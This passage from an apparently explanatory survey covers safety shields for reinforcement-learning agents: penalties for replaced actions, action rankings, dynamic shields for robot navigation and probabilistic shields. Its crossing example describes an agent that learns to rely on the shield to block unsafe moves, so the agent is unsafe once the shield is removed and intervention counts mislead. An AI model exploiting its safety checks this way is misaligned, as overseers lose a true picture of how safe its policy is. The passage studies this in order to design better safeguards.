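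| Treatment of the replaced action | Learned value of driving on | Learned value of stopping | What the agent does | How often the shield intervenes | Reward earned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | −1.2 | 0 | always stops | never | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0.6 | 0 | always drives on | 20% of crossings | 0.8 |
| Reward of the executed action | 0.8 | 0 | always drives on | 20% of crossings | 0.8 |

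With a large penalty, the agent becomes so cautious that the shield never intervenes, but the car never crosses. With a small penalty or none, the agent earns the most reward by letting the shield decide. If engineers then removed the shield, the car would drive into traffic at every fifth crossing. The intervention rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how good a policy is.

If the agent could observe the traffic, even a small penalty would teach it to stop only when the crossing is blocked. The shield would then rarely intervene, without reducing the reward. Crediting the executed action would assign the same value to stopping and driving on at a blocked crossing, so the agent would not learn to prefer the safe action.

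Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training, whether the agent receives credit or a penalty for the actions the shield replaces. An agent that receives credit never has to learn to avoid those actions, and a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

They also propose making corrections less arbitrary by having the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the first safe one, and chooses an action the agent did not name only if the whole list is unsafe. The agent can also learn more from each correction. If it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, for example, it can update its estimates for those three and for the executed action in a single step.

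They tested rankings of one and three actions, each with and without penalties, on a 15-by-9 grid where a robot had to visit two regions without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The other three learned a worse one. This experiment comes closest to addressing how often a shield intervenes, since a longer ranking leaves fewer cases in which the shield has to pick its own action. But the paper plots only the reward per episode and does not count corrections. It also does not explain why the penalties hurt performance, though the crossing shows one way they can.

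The evidence on training with a shield is mixed. In a driving task in the same paper, a car had to circle a block without touching the walls. The shielded agent received no penalties, learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the water tank. The 2018 version adds a small Pac-Man-style maze, which the shielded agent cleared from the first episode. The shield made no difference to performance in the underwater game Seaquest, which appears only in the longer version.

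In the platoon, by contrast, agents trained with a shield earned 22 to 44 percent less than agents that received the same shield only after training. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues call for more experiments to understand this effect. They do not say whether the agent received a penalty or credit for replaced actions during training, so we cannot tell from the results which treatment caused the loss. The tasks may also differ because crashes were common enough in the driving and maze tasks for a shield to save the agent many failed episodes, while some of the platoon agents with a randomly driving leader rarely crashed even without a shield.

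### Shields that adapt while running

All the shields described so far enforce rules that engineers fix in advance. A robot exploring an unknown building, however, discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the safety specification. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a *dynamic shield* that adapts to these changes.

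Their method divides the robot's surroundings into grid cells and computes one small shield for each cell in advance, as if that cell were the only obstacle. At runtime, it combines the shields for all cells that turn out to contain obstacles:

1. It keeps only the actions that every one of these shields allows.
2. It removes actions that lead to a state with no allowed action left, and repeats this until no such states remain.

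The second step is necessary because the robot can reach a state where two shields allow no action in common. One may allow only a left turn to avoid its obstacle and the other only a right turn, so the combined shield has to keep the robot out of such states.

The robot sees only a square area around itself, and the shield keeps it from crossing the edge because an obstacle may stand just outside. The robot can still move one step and discover an obstacle that leaves the new shield without any safe action. In that case the old shield remains in use until the robot reaches a position from which a new one can take over. This is safe as long as the obstacles do not move, because the old shield keeps the robot inside an area the robot has already seen. Corsi and colleagues call the procedure *safe handover*, but the handover is from one shield to the next, not from the shield back to the agent.

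They tested the method on 70 random navigation problems in simulation, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

| Width of a grid cell | Preparation before the run |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 min 12 s |
| 0.08 | 7 min 15 s |
| 0.06 | 19 min |

Even the coarsest grid has 400 cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to prepare a shield for each. Adapting the shield during the run took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. The robot's model uses time steps of 0.1 seconds, so on the slower problems a real robot would have to pause or continue with an outdated shield.

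Corsi and colleagues do not give a bound on recovery or measure interventions. Their definition of minimal intervention forbids unnecessary deviation at each step separately. Their shields meet this condition by construction, so they report only computation times.

When several corrections are safe, their shield picks the one closest to the controller's action. They note that this doesn't guarantee good results in the long run, and they describe how to choose the best correction as an open problem. Ten years earlier, k-stabilizing shields were one answer to it for finite-state designs.

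In some of their simulations the robot got stuck, which they call a known issue in shielding. They do not analyze the cause, but it resembles the case of the robot in front of the parked forklift. Their controller has the whole map, while the shield treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle. The controller can therefore keep steering toward an opening that the shield still treats as an obstacle. If each correction leaves the robot roughly where it was, the controller will produce much the same action again. If this is what happened, state feedback did not prevent long deviations in these runs.

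One method cannot represent all the work of 2025 and 2026, but a per-step rule like this cannot provide a recovery bound by itself, however fast the shield adapts. A bound would need either a limit on how often the agent errs or corrections that lead the agent to states where its next choices are safe.

Other recent shields adjust as information arrives about an environment whose model is partly unknown at first. Corsi and colleagues list *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) among these methods. A better model can reduce the number of interventions, because the shield has to guard against fewer possible events.

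Using probabilities can reduce a shield's interference further. In the 2019 talk *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer pointed out that no worst-case shield exists for the original Pac-Man game. The talk proposed observing how each ghost moves and using this to build a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which every action leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. The shield then limits the probability of a collision over a finite number of steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses guarantees of this kind.

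In the platoon, a shield that allowed a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 for a single maneuver would let the follower keep its speed at a distance of 24 m, where a worst-case shield must make it brake. The shield would then correct the agent less often, but the agent could take that risk many times over a run of 2,000 time units.
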